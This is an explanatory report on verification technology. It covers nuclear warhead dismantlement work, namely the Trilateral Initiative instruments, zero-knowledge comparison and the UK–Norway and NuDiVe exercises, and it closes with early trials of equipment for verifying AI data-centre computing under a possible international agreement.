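American laboratories built the first prototype and showed it to Russian and IAEA experts at Los Alamos in June 1999. The laboratories deliberately tried several designs in one instrument, from standard IAEA software on a desktop computer to a custom-built microcomputer with very little software. The experts then wrote joint specifications for the AVNG.

A second American prototype went further by measuring a real secret component in front of Russian officials. The demonstration took place at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. It was not formally part of the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same American and Russian experts took part in both. Besides the original three attributes, the instrument checked three more: whether the plutonium was free of oxide, whether it was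 roughly symmetrical, and whether it dated from before 1997.

The Americans began in open mode with two unclassified samples, a lopsided stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. They then switched to secure mode and measured a pit from a nuclear weapon. The lights showed that it had the declared characteristics, while its gamma-ray spectrum, exact mass and exact isotope ratio remained secret. The Russian visitors chose the oxide for a repeat measurement in secure mode, to check that the lights matched the earlier result. Finally, the Americans showed that the instrument shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier, and invited the visitors to examine the equipment.

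This trial was bolder than the *Slava* experiment in one respect, because the host exposed a bare weapon component instead of a complete warhead in a launcher. But the Americans had built the instrument, kept it in their custody and supplied everything it measured, so the demonstration was better evidence that a host could protect its secrets than that a suspicious visitor could trust the instrument's lights.

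Both prototypes also developed intermittent faults in secure mode that did not occur in open mode, where engineers could see diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues report that the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. They suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, behind another barrier to prevent tampering. In a real inspection, such a fault could have led inspectors to suspect a genuine component, and the secrecy rules would have made the fault hard to explain.

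### The Russian-built instrument

The AVNG was unfinished when the Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and American and Russian laboratories completed it under another agreement between their governments. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the United States paid for it and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built it. The Russian engineers enclosed the detectors in a shielded room instead of the cabinets the Americans had used, and relied more on software to control access to information.

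American observers came to Sarov in June 2009 for a three-day demonstration, but they never entered the area where the instrument stood. They sat in a conference room with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over an object each morning that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in the recording. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, list these items:

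| Item | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
| "Imitator" emitting neutrons and gamma rays | No | No plutonium to measure | No plutonium to measure |

The instrument displayed the correct pattern of lights every time. For the one assay in secure mode, the Russians used the plutonium with a ratio of 0.25 and filled in the grooves that marked its container as unclassified, so the instrument treated it as a secret item. They also opened doors at the wrong moment, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as intended.

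These tests were fairly easy. The imitator's gamma rays did not resemble plutonium's, and nobody tried to build a more convincing fake or rig the software. The Russians had made a fourth source, containing 2 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.10. It lay almost exactly on both thresholds, where mistakes are most likely, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it at the demonstration. The Russians did not measure a real pit either. The instrument had been designed for the IAEA, which was not in the audience and would have had to authenticate it separately before using it.

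### Why inspections never began

In their 2002 final report, the working group's experts said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from verifying this kind of material. They had essentially agreed on arrangements for two storage facilities, at Mayak in Russia and the Savannah River site in the United States. The governments declared the study complete and promised further three-party talks, but these talks never took place.

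The engineering was probably less ready than the experts suggested. Less than a year earlier, Shea had written that significant work remained before the host and the agency could accept the instrument. The parties had no finished AVNG and no agreed way to authenticate one. They had also worked only on plutonium, although many warhead components contain highly enriched uranium. Still, a government that wanted inspections could have paid for more work, as the United States did when it funded the AVNG for several more years.

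The legal terms were closer to completion. The parties needed a new agreement because existing ones let nuclear-weapon states withdraw material and required declarations that would have revealed secrets. Rockwood, a lawyer who worked on the project at the IAEA, says that the parties negotiated a model agreement between 1999 and 2001 and that governments could still use it. However, they had not agreed on how hard plutonium must be to recover before monitoring could stop. In parallel talks on plutonium disposal, the Americans proposed mixing plutonium into glass with highly radioactive waste. Russian experts objected that a country could too easily recover the plutonium. The Americans replied that the radiation would be enough of a deterrent, especially as they had other plutonium that would be easier to use.

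Cost was probably a minor obstacle. An unofficial estimate put inspections at $10 million a year. By comparison, disposing of 34 tonnes of plutonium in each country would cost about $6.6 billion in the United States and $2 billion in Russia. The parties never agreed on an official estimate or on who would pay.

Political interest in the Trilateral Initiative faded in both countries. In 2000 they signed the agreement to dispose of those 34 tonnes, which took attention away from the initiative. According to Shea, a different American team negotiated the agreement and told the IAEA only when the talks were nearly over. George W. Bush's administration then withdrew support for a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was also less interested than its predecessor. Mayhew thinks that calling the project a feasibility study made it easier to fund but also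 too easy to abandon.

Russia's decision about what to store at Mayak may have mattered as much. Yan and Glaser report that Russia eventually chose to store only plutonium it had already converted to unclassified forms. The store therefore no longer needed an instrument for measuring secret components, and measurements there could not show whether the plutonium had come from warheads.

The loss of political interest best explains why the talks stopped when they did. Mayhew and Shea both take this view, although Shea had run the project and so had reason to think well of its technical work. In their later review, Mayhew and colleagues also give some weight to the unresolved questions of authentication and irreversibility. With more political support, the parties could have kept working on these questions, but the working group had no proven answer to authentication, and the problem remains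 unsolved after several changes of government.

### Simpler computers

One line of research tries to make the computer so simple that both sides can check it. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only about 4,200 transistors. Modern chips have billions, many far too small for inspectors to examine one by one. The makers of an old chip also had no reason to plant a hidden switch for cheating in warhead inspections, because they did not know it would be used in them. Inspectors would still have to check the detector and the software, and confirm that the chip was genuinely old. Britain and Norway also built a low-cost information barrier as part of their joint work on warhead dismantlement.

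Between 2005 and 2008, American engineers built an attribute instrument from ordinary commercial parts. They bought the parts "blind" and selected them at random, so that a saboteur would have trouble knowing which ones to rig.

### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Physicists have also looked for ways to avoid collecting secret data at all. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), three researchers at Princeton and Microsoft proposed adapting the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement in this case is that two warheads are the same.

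Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the idea with neutrons and small detectors that form visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The detectors contain no electronics. The procedure works like this:

1. The two sides agree on a total, $N_{\max}$, which is the number of bubbles that each detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
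2. The host works out in private how many bubbles, $N_i$, detector $i$ would show behind a genuine warhead. It then exposes that detector to just enough neutrons to produce $N_{\max} - N_i$ bubbles.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of these preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with the warhead under inspection.
4. Both sides expose the warheads to the neutron source and count the bubbles.

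If the inspected warhead is genuine, each detector ends up with about

$$(N_{\max} - N_i) + N_i = N_{\max}$$

bubbles. The inspector sees the same total everywhere, apart from random variation, and learns nothing about the warhead's shape or materials. If the warhead is a fake that lets through $N_i'$ neutrons' worth of bubbles instead, the total differs by $N_i' - N_i$ and a pattern appears. That pattern can reveal secrets, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. It also means that an honest host has to prepare the detectors very accurately.

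A dishonest host could preload a set of detectors to match its fake, but it would not know which object the inspector was going to pair with that set. With one reference and one inspected warhead, it would have an even chance of getting away with this once. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. For a group of $n$ warheads including the reference, a host who faked all the others would escape detection in a single round with a probability of at most

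$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that a fake passes even with the wrong detectors. For ten warheads and $\beta = 0.1$, this is 19 per cent.

The experiment used 2-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. Philippe and colleagues tested one arrangement of cubes that matched the reference arrangement and four that did not, using seven detectors, a single viewing angle and neutrons of one energy. They confirmed the match without revealing the pattern of the cubes, and could identify objects that differed significantly from the reference. With about 1,200 bubbles in each detector, the count varies by roughly 3 per cent by chance, so detecting very small changes would require more measurements. A real warhead would be a much harder test, because it contains material that fissions and emits neutrons of its own.

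Other researchers have concentrated on materials. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports tests of a template method that responds to particular isotopes as well as to an object's shape. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier whose analogue circuits measure only agreed parts of the neutron signal. In tests on highly enriched uranium, which the Trilateral Initiative did not get to, the barrier cleared genuine samples and rejected a depleted uranium fake with high confidence.

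*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes a way to compare how well these methods keep secrets. It measures how much an inspector learns from a test, given what the inspector already knew and which details the host wants to protect. Two governments could use this measure to compare very different instruments, but they would first have to agree on those assumptions.

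Zero-knowledge tests greatly reduce the need to trust a computer, but like other template methods, they work only if the reference warhead is genuine and nobody swaps it.

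## Mock warhead dismantlement with non-nuclear states, 2007 onwards

The Trilateral Initiative would have sent inspectors from many countries to check American and Russian plutonium, but scientists from nuclear-armed states did most of the design work. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began a joint research programme to develop verification methods. They described this programme, the UK–Norway Initiative, as the first attempt of its kind. Over the next 15 years British and Norwegian teams, and then larger groups of countries, acted out inspections using stand-ins for warheads.

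### What Norway could offer and what it could not learn

Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all parties undertake to pursue disarmament "under strict and effective international control". *The United Kingdom–Norway Initiative on the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement*, a 2012 presentation by the two countries, quotes that phrase at the start. Non-nuclear states also have a practical reason to take part. If a nuclear power announces that it has destroyed its warheads, other governments have to decide whether to believe it. Norwegian scientists who reviewed Britain's earlier research warned that those governments might distrust an information barrier designed only by nuclear powers, even if it worked.

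But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also limits what a non-nuclear state may learn. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others acquire the bomb, a ban that had already constrained the Trilateral Initiative, and Article II bars non-nuclear states from seeking or receiving such help. If American and Russian inspectors learned each other's secrets, the main harm would be to the host's security, and a host could choose to accept it. Britain could not make that choice with Norway, because revealing how to build a warhead could put both countries in breach of the treaty. Norwegian inspectors therefore had a duty to avoid learning such information.

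The British government also had political reasons for researching verification. In March 2007 it won a parliamentary vote to keep the country's nuclear weapons, but more than a quarter of the governing Labour Party's MPs voted against it. That year the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said she wanted Britain to become a "disarmament laboratory". Plant (2019) argues in *The Disarmament Laboratory* that verification research helped Labour's leaders reassure the party's nuclear sceptics, but doubts that this was the whole motive. Britain has also reduced its own arsenal, but without outside verification.

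### The 2009 exercise in Norway

The planners invented a treaty between Torland, a nuclear-armed kingdom, and Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons. Torland would dismantle one of its last ten "Odin" bombs while Luvanian inspectors checked. Norway and Britain swapped their real roles for the exercise. Norwegians played the Torland hosts, at a site in Norway, because they knew no warhead secrets to give away, and the British played the inspectors. The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that emits gamma rays, instead of plutonium.

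The British team visited in December 2008 to see the site and negotiate the checks. It asked to measure the bomb outside its container, to be sure the reading came from the bomb. The hosts refused because they suspected a ploy, and the team admitted that it had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape.

The team returned in June 2009 for the dismantlement, which lasted several days. Its main task was to maintain a chain of custody, the continuous evidence that the declared item had passed through every stage and that nobody had opened its container or swapped the contents. The inspectors could not watch the hosts take the bomb apart, so they had to secure the area around the work. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how they did this:

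1. They swept the empty area with gamma and neutron detectors to look for hidden radioactive material, then put seals on the inside of the building.
2. They used the information barrier to check that the closed container held the declared type of material.
3. While the hosts worked out of sight, the inspectors scanned every person, tool and container going in or out, except the sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts.
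4. After each stage they used the barrier again on the container that was supposed to hold the bomb's core, and ordinary detectors on all the others, which should have held nothing radioactive.
5. They sealed the container with the core, and at the end they swept the area again.

The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors added glitter in clear glue to make each one unique, much as engineers had done with the reflective tags for missiles. They photographed the glitter and later flicked between the old and new pictures on a screen, where any change would appear to blink. This worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. Applying and checking so many seals also took a lot of time. At one point, an employee who had not been told about the exercise pulled on a sealed door. The planners supplied imaginary camera footage to show that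 this was an accident, but in a real inspection it could have become a serious dispute.

The hosts shrouded some of their dismantling tools, and the inspectors could not seal objects they were not allowed to see. A shroud could have hidden a shielded container for stolen material, or a radioactive source for faking a reading. The hosts also had trouble protecting their secrets. Under the agreed plan, their own staff would take all the measurements, but after a misunderstanding the hosts let the inspectors take them. The inspectors sometimes outnumbered their escorts and could take readings unsupervised.

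The inspectors reported a "high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the whole process, and they praised the hosts' cooperation. But none of their methods could show that the object was an Odin bomb to begin with, which is known as the initialisation problem. The barrier had shown a green light all four times, but any container with enough cobalt-60 in it would presumably have passed. Both teams also noticed several points at which the hosts could have diverted material, although the hosts could not have known about them in advance.

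### The 2010 exercise at a British weapons site

The Norwegian site was not high-security, so the hosts had enforced secrecy and safety rules only lightly. In December 2010 the two countries returned to their real roles for a stricter exercise at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. They used a low-security building that was not used to dismantle real warheads. The Norwegian team included people who had worked as inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty. The planners told the British hosts to put security first, act as if they had little experience of inspections, and wait for requests instead of volunteering help.

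The teams acted out only a preliminary visit to the building where a bomb would arrive. They negotiated on the first day, visited the building on the second and reviewed the exercise on the third. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2012), the Norwegians wanted plans of the building to look for ways that material could be smuggled out. The hosts refused, saying that the layout was part of the site's physical security. They also would not describe how the bomb's container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal would protect it or whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector.

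The hosts also limited each visit to four inspectors and 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation safety. Weapons sites do have such rules, but the hosts also wanted small groups and short visits because they are easier to control. An inspector cannot easily tell how much of such a limit is needed for safety. The two sides then discovered that they had understood the time limit differently. The Norwegians thought the 75 minutes applied to the room with the container, while the hosts counted all time in the building, including the time visitors spent changing into protective clothing, which took up a significant part of the visit.

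The teams also tried a way to stop a host from supplying rigged seals. The Norwegians picked two sets at random from the hosts' supply and took one away to pull apart, while the hosts put the other on the container. If the hosts had rigged half of the seals, the chance that five seals picked for testing were all genuine would have been only about 3 per cent. But the method only works if nobody can swap the other set before use. The seals were supposed to stay in a clear plastic bag in view of both teams, but both lost sight of them on the way to the container.

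The Norwegian inspectors met the visit's formal objectives but had little confidence in the results. They could not identify the possible diversion routes or see how the building fitted into the rest of the dismantling process. The planners wanted to learn how much security rules would interfere with an inspection, so they had expected the inspectors to be dissatisfied.

### An information barrier designed by both countries

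Meanwhile, British and Norwegian engineers were developing the information barrier. They agreed on a design, and each country built a prototype. It had a germanium gamma-ray detector and a battery-powered box with a green light and a red one. The box deleted its data after every measurement. The engineers used standard commercial parts in separate modules, so that before a measurement the inspecting party could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed.

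The 2009 version of the barrier could recognise only cobalt-60. By 2012 the engineers had adapted it to plutonium, and that autumn they tested it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of a few hundred grams. They improved the calculations and in 2014 tested the barrier again on standard samples of known composition. Like the Trilateral Initiative's instrument, the barrier checked whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, but did not check the mass.

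The engineers also wrote the software in two languages to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. One was Ada, which a separate program has to translate into instructions for the processor. The other was assembly code, which is much closer to those instructions. Assembly code leaves less room for a rigged translation but is usually harder for people to read. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the barrier as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. Even with a joint design, inspectors would have had to authenticate each device.

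### LETTERPRESS and the first NuDiVe exercise

The United States and Sweden later joined Britain and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which then had two nuclear-armed and two non-nuclear members. The four countries' first project was LETTERPRESS, a role-playing exercise in 2017. It was held at a real military site, RAF Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017). *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) adds that the four countries wanted their work to inform a larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV).

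The US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, had launched the IPNDV in December 2014. After three years of mostly conceptual work, it turned to practical trials. France and Germany organised the first Nuclear Disarmament Verification exercise, or NuDiVe, in September 2019 at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. About 30 experts from 13 countries took part as hosts, inspectors or independent evaluators, according to the Global Partnership's *NuDiVe 2022 Exercise*. The exercise focused on the dismantlement of the warhead by the host, which inspectors cannot watch, and tested whether they could still rule out the diversion of nuclear material. That December, Canadian scientists showed members of the partnership how muon tomography, which uses particles created by cosmic rays, could help find nuclear material in a closed container, according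 to IPNDV's *Phase II Summary Report*.

### The 2022 inspection that failed

The second NuDiVe exercise ran for five days in April 2022, in the same building at Jülich. The organisers planned for seven inspectors and seven hosts, according to Universität Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022). The teams acted out a later inspection in a series, as a fictional state reduced its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. Californium and barium imitated the radiation from about 50 grams of plutonium. The teams stayed in different hotels and had little private contact, to keep the atmosphere professional and somewhat adversarial.

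This time the inspectors had much better equipment. The table is based on NuDiVe's own documentation of the exercise.

| Equipment | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma-ray camera | Find radioactive material hidden in the dismantling room | Easier than sweeping the walls by hand |
| American template instrument | Check that the warhead was the same one as before | Used before dismantling, with a new template recorded afterwards |
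| Portal monitor | Detect 50 g or more of unshielded plutonium leaving the area | No alarm when the other containers left |
| Electronic seal with a fibre-optic loop | Record any opening of the container with the nuclear material | Its terminal failed during sealing |
| Five video cameras | Watch the rooms and one another | One failed at the critical moment |
| Adhesive seals | Close off doors and other possible diversion routes | Took a great deal of time |

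The hosts were supposed to seal the container of nuclear material as soon as they finished dismantling the warhead. Instead, the teams agreed to deal with the other containers first. The hosts then proposed sealing the nuclear material container in the equipment room, because they mistakenly thought they needed the video terminal there. The inspectors present agreed without consulting their leader. The hosts moved the unsealed container into that room, which nobody had swept for radioactive material, with only one inspector watching it. One of the room's two cameras then froze for a few minutes. When the terminal for the electronic seal also failed, technicians brought in a replacement that nobody had declared authenticated.

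The inspectors reviewed the video and could not rule out that a host leaning over the container had removed something. Nobody had scanned the cart underneath it either. The inspectors also considered that their own colleague might have been distracted or bribed. The templates could not resolve these doubts. The template checked before dismantling was of a warhead without its high explosives, not of the separated nuclear material, and the new template would only show whether the container changed from then on. On the last day the inspectors announced that they could not confirm that the dismantling had taken place without diversion. The hosts accepted part of the blame but remained confident that no material could have gone missing.

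The organisers attributed much of the trouble to poor preparation. The pandemic had kept the teams from meeting in person beforehand, and governments' travel rules forced late changes to the participant list. Several participants were new to verification. The evaluators also criticised the organisers for letting a single inspector work alone and for putting too many people in a small area. Evaluators had asked for more flexible procedures after the 2019 exercise, but in 2022 they recommended stricter ones, with a controller who could step in when something went wrong.

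### Recent work and missing countries

By June 2024 the IPNDV had 30 member countries and the European Union, and its third phase was due to run through 2025. According to the European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), members were using the same fictional state to study a reduction to 500 warheads and then to zero. They also planned more work on how to show that a place contains no warheads, how to verify what happens to the material afterwards, and what inspectors could do without radiation measurements.

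Other institutions are also training people. In April 2026 the University of the Western Cape and two partner organisations held a workshop in Cape Town for non-nuclear states. Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist, told participants that the likelihood of being caught often does more to secure compliance than the severity of punishment, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Speaks at Cape Town Workshop on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

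The United States, Britain and France all sent experts to NuDiVe in 2019, but Russia and China did not. Their absence is a serious gap, because the United States and its allies already trust one another more than they trust Russia or China. Britain and China held at least one technical meeting on verification in 2014, but Plant reports that there has been no public briefing on it. Russian students took part in some of the UK–Norway Initiative's later exercises.

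### Do friendly exercises rehearse cooperation more than verification?

Much evidence supports this criticism. The published accounts of the 2009, 2010 and 2022 exercises mention no host told to cheat, whereas the organisers of the 1967 American test had mixed in fake weapons. The later exercises therefore cannot show how likely inspectors are to catch a cheating host, a likelihood Persbo considers very important. One of Britain's aims in its work with Norway was to help non-nuclear states understand how complicated dismantlement is, and it regarded workable inspection procedures as a bonus.

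The organisers reply that the exercises are preparation. France and Germany accept that verification rules will have to fit a specific treaty, which governments will negotiate only when international conditions allow, but they argue that practical work now will help the negotiators later. Before the 2019 exercise, one organiser told an NTI interviewer that participants should test the proposed procedures and that a separate team would criticise the exercise itself. The leader of a NuDiVe inspection team later said that nobody could have learned the same lessons at a desk, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*.

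That is a fair defence of the exercises as a way to find faulty procedures. Without running them, planners would probably not have predicted the peeling seals or the argument over what counted as the building. The 2022 inspectors also showed that people in a friendly exercise can refuse to approve a result, and they were right to refuse on the evidence they had, even though nobody had planned a diversion. But the evaluators thought the organisers seemed disappointed, and the organisers later wrote that more intervention might have made the inspection "a full success". If organisers step in to keep the chain of custody intact, they learn less about how often it breaks. They could test detection more directly by giving the hosts sealed orders to divert material in some exercises and to behave honestly in others.

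The British and Norwegian exercises also raised questions about what "high confidence" means when access is so restricted, and about how inspectors gain or lose it. The 2009 inspectors were highly confident after working with helpful hosts, despite what both countries later called "obvious weaknesses" in the methods. The 2010 inspectors, whose hosts were unhelpful, had little confidence, but they had also received much less information and made only a preliminary visit, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the hosts' manner from that of weaker evidence.

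King's College London designed student exercises to separate confidence from trust. Its researchers defined confidence as a judgment based on evidence, and trust as a belief in the other side's good intentions. They controlled both the technical information available to the students and the human factors that might affect trust, then used questionnaires, interviews and observation to study how the students' assessments changed. By April 2015 they had run six exercises in Norway with students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and were still analysing the results. The UK-Norway Initiative had already concluded that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the verification process.

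## First trials of equipment for verifying AI computing, 2025–2026

At Jülich in 2022, inspectors refused to approve a dismantling because they had lost track of one container for a few minutes. Anyone verifying AI computing would have to keep track of thousands of processors that run day and night and can switch from a permitted task to a forbidden one without visible change. Since 2025, engineers have built and tested the first equipment for this on a very small scale.

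AI systems run on specialised processors called AI chips, and the trials so far have mostly used Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200. Data centres connect thousands of these chips into clusters, mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips run a model on large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, they use a finished model to answer requests, without changing its weights. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words.

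An agreement to slow AI development might forbid training new models but let companies keep serving old ones. The prover (the operator making a claim about its computing) might then need to convince the verifier that "this cluster only served existing models". Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives other examples, such as a claim that a company's own researchers are using a model that passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. The prover also wants to protect its weights, training methods and customers' messages.

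The verifier must establish that the declared work happened as described, which engineers call correctness, and that the chips did nothing else, which they call completeness. Completeness is usually harder to check because confirming every declared job may not reveal an undeclared one on the same chips.

### How the methods work

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. A tap copies the data passing through a cable. On optical fibre, it can be a glass splitter that diverts part of the light to a second device. That device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. The same data always produce the same hash, and with a suitable method nobody can feasibly construct different data to match it. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and could later pick some of them and require the prover to send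 the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the prover had altered those data in the meantime, the hashes would no longer match.

Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the cables leaving a data centre would add less than 0.01 per cent to its cost. Taps on the cables between the chips would add about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, because those cables carry far more data. These taps would probably have to record random samples of the data instead of all of it.

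A bandwidth limit restricts how much data groups of chips can exchange. During large-scale training, the groups constantly send one another gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. During inference, each group can work almost alone, receiving questions and sending out answers. A low enough limit should therefore severely slow training and leave inference nearly unaffected. The verifier only needs to measure how much data crosses the link and doesn't need to see its contents.

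Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the recorded work on separate hardware to see whether the results match. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes doing this in a sealed room inside the prover's data centre. At least three sets of computers would check each sample, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no result would leave the room unless their outputs matched. The room would serve as an information barrier, like the cabinets engineers built around warhead detectors.

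Power sensing uses instruments outside the chips to measure their electricity consumption and infer what kind of work they are doing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes these measurements as noisy and coarse, but notes that this can be an advantage when the prover wants to protect commercial secrets.

In hardware attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about the software it is running. Some current chips can do this. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending it to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls. But the verifier has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, present versions also give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and don't suit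 the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes. The report considers attestation insufficient on its own when a rival state holds the hardware.

### How many records to check

Recomputing everything would need about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier would check a random sample. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $n$ of them. Each check misses the false records with probability $1-f$, and all $n$ checks miss them with probability $(1-f)^n$. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

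$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

If one record in a thousand is false, the probability of finding at least one false record in 3,000 checks is $P = 1-0.999^{3000}$, or about 95 per cent. The table gives Cankaya's results for other sample sizes.

| Random checks | Chance of a find if 1% are false | Chance of a find if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
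| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more checks for a billion records than for a million. A computer could also run thousands of checks a day, whereas START allowed each side only ten warhead inspections a year. However, the same fraction of records hides more work at a larger cluster. One record in a thousand at a cluster of 100,000 chips is roughly the output of 100 chips. If a prover falsified only one record in a million, 3,000 checks would have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a false record.

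The formula also depends on several assumptions. The verifier must choose records at random after the prover has committed to them, so that the prover cannot alter the ones about to be checked. Every false record must be as likely to be selected as any other, and a check must always detect a false record. If each check detected only half of them, the 95 per cent would fall to 78 per cent. The records must cover all the work the chips did, because no sample can include a job that nobody recorded. Taps and memory erasure are meant to address this last assumption.

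### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

A check must also pass true records, which is difficult because a model can produce different text from the same input even when no one is cheating. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though its software was set to always pick the highest-scoring token.

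DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", distinguishes these harmless differences from signs that the prover used another model or changed its settings:

1. The prover and the verifier agree on a random seed, a starting number that makes a computer's "random" choices repeatable.
2. To write each token, the prover's model gives every candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds a random number $g_i$ generated from the seed, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total, $z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$.
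3. The verifier runs the recorded text through its own copy of the model and calculates the totals with the same seed. If its highest-scoring token $\hat{t}$ is the recorded token $t^*$, the difference $\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$ is zero. Otherwise $\delta$ measures how far the recorded token fell short.
4. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs, which can include runs on different chips.

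Rounding usually changes the chosen token only when two candidates are almost tied, so $\delta$ stays small. The wrong model or settings tend to produce more or larger mismatches. The prover doesn't have to do any extra computing, and the verifier can process a whole text at once, often three to five times as efficiently as the prover generated it.

The researchers tried this on three openly available models, with about a million tokens for each of nine configurations. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. When they stored the model's weights at much lower precision, a common way to save money, the test needed 300 tokens to separate the altered model from the honest one almost perfectly. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method was weakest on the largest model when the honest runs came from a mixture of chips, where it could not reliably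 detect a slight change in temperature. It could reliably detect that change when both sides used identical hardware and software.

Karvonen and colleagues judged the test at settings that would wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest batches, which is too many for the sampling scheme described above. In 3,000 checks, about 30 honest batches would fail, give or take five or six. If one record in a thousand were false, the verifier could not pick out the three real violations from these false alarms. It would need either a stricter threshold with larger batches or a second, more exact check on any batch that fails. Cankaya thinks exact reproduction is possible if the prover logs a few details, such as how many requests the chip processed together. A mismatch could still come from a hardware fault or a software error, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

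Cryptographers offer another way to protect secrets during verification, the zero-knowledge proof, which physicists also adapted for warheads. The prover would show mathematically that a certain model produced a certain output, without revealing the weights. In one demonstration, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would occupy one A100 for four weeks, which a large data centre could easily spare. But leading models are far larger, and existing proof systems do not reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a backup plan until they mature.

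### The bandwidth-limit prototype

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 30 July 2026) describes one of the few complete trials. The trial used two servers, each with two A100 chips, joined by a single 100-gigabit link. A small program on each server recorded how much data crossed the link while the servers ran permitted and forbidden workloads.

| Workload | Traffic between the two nodes |
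|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two models | About 1 to 3 GB a second on average |
| Training designed to communicate less | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB a second |
| Answering text requests | About 10 kB a second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 kB a second |
| Proposed cap | 1 MB a second |

Ordinary training used roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. The low-communication method cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged it. Video generation, which the researchers had worried about, stayed under the cap because the chips spent most of their time computing and seldom sent data.

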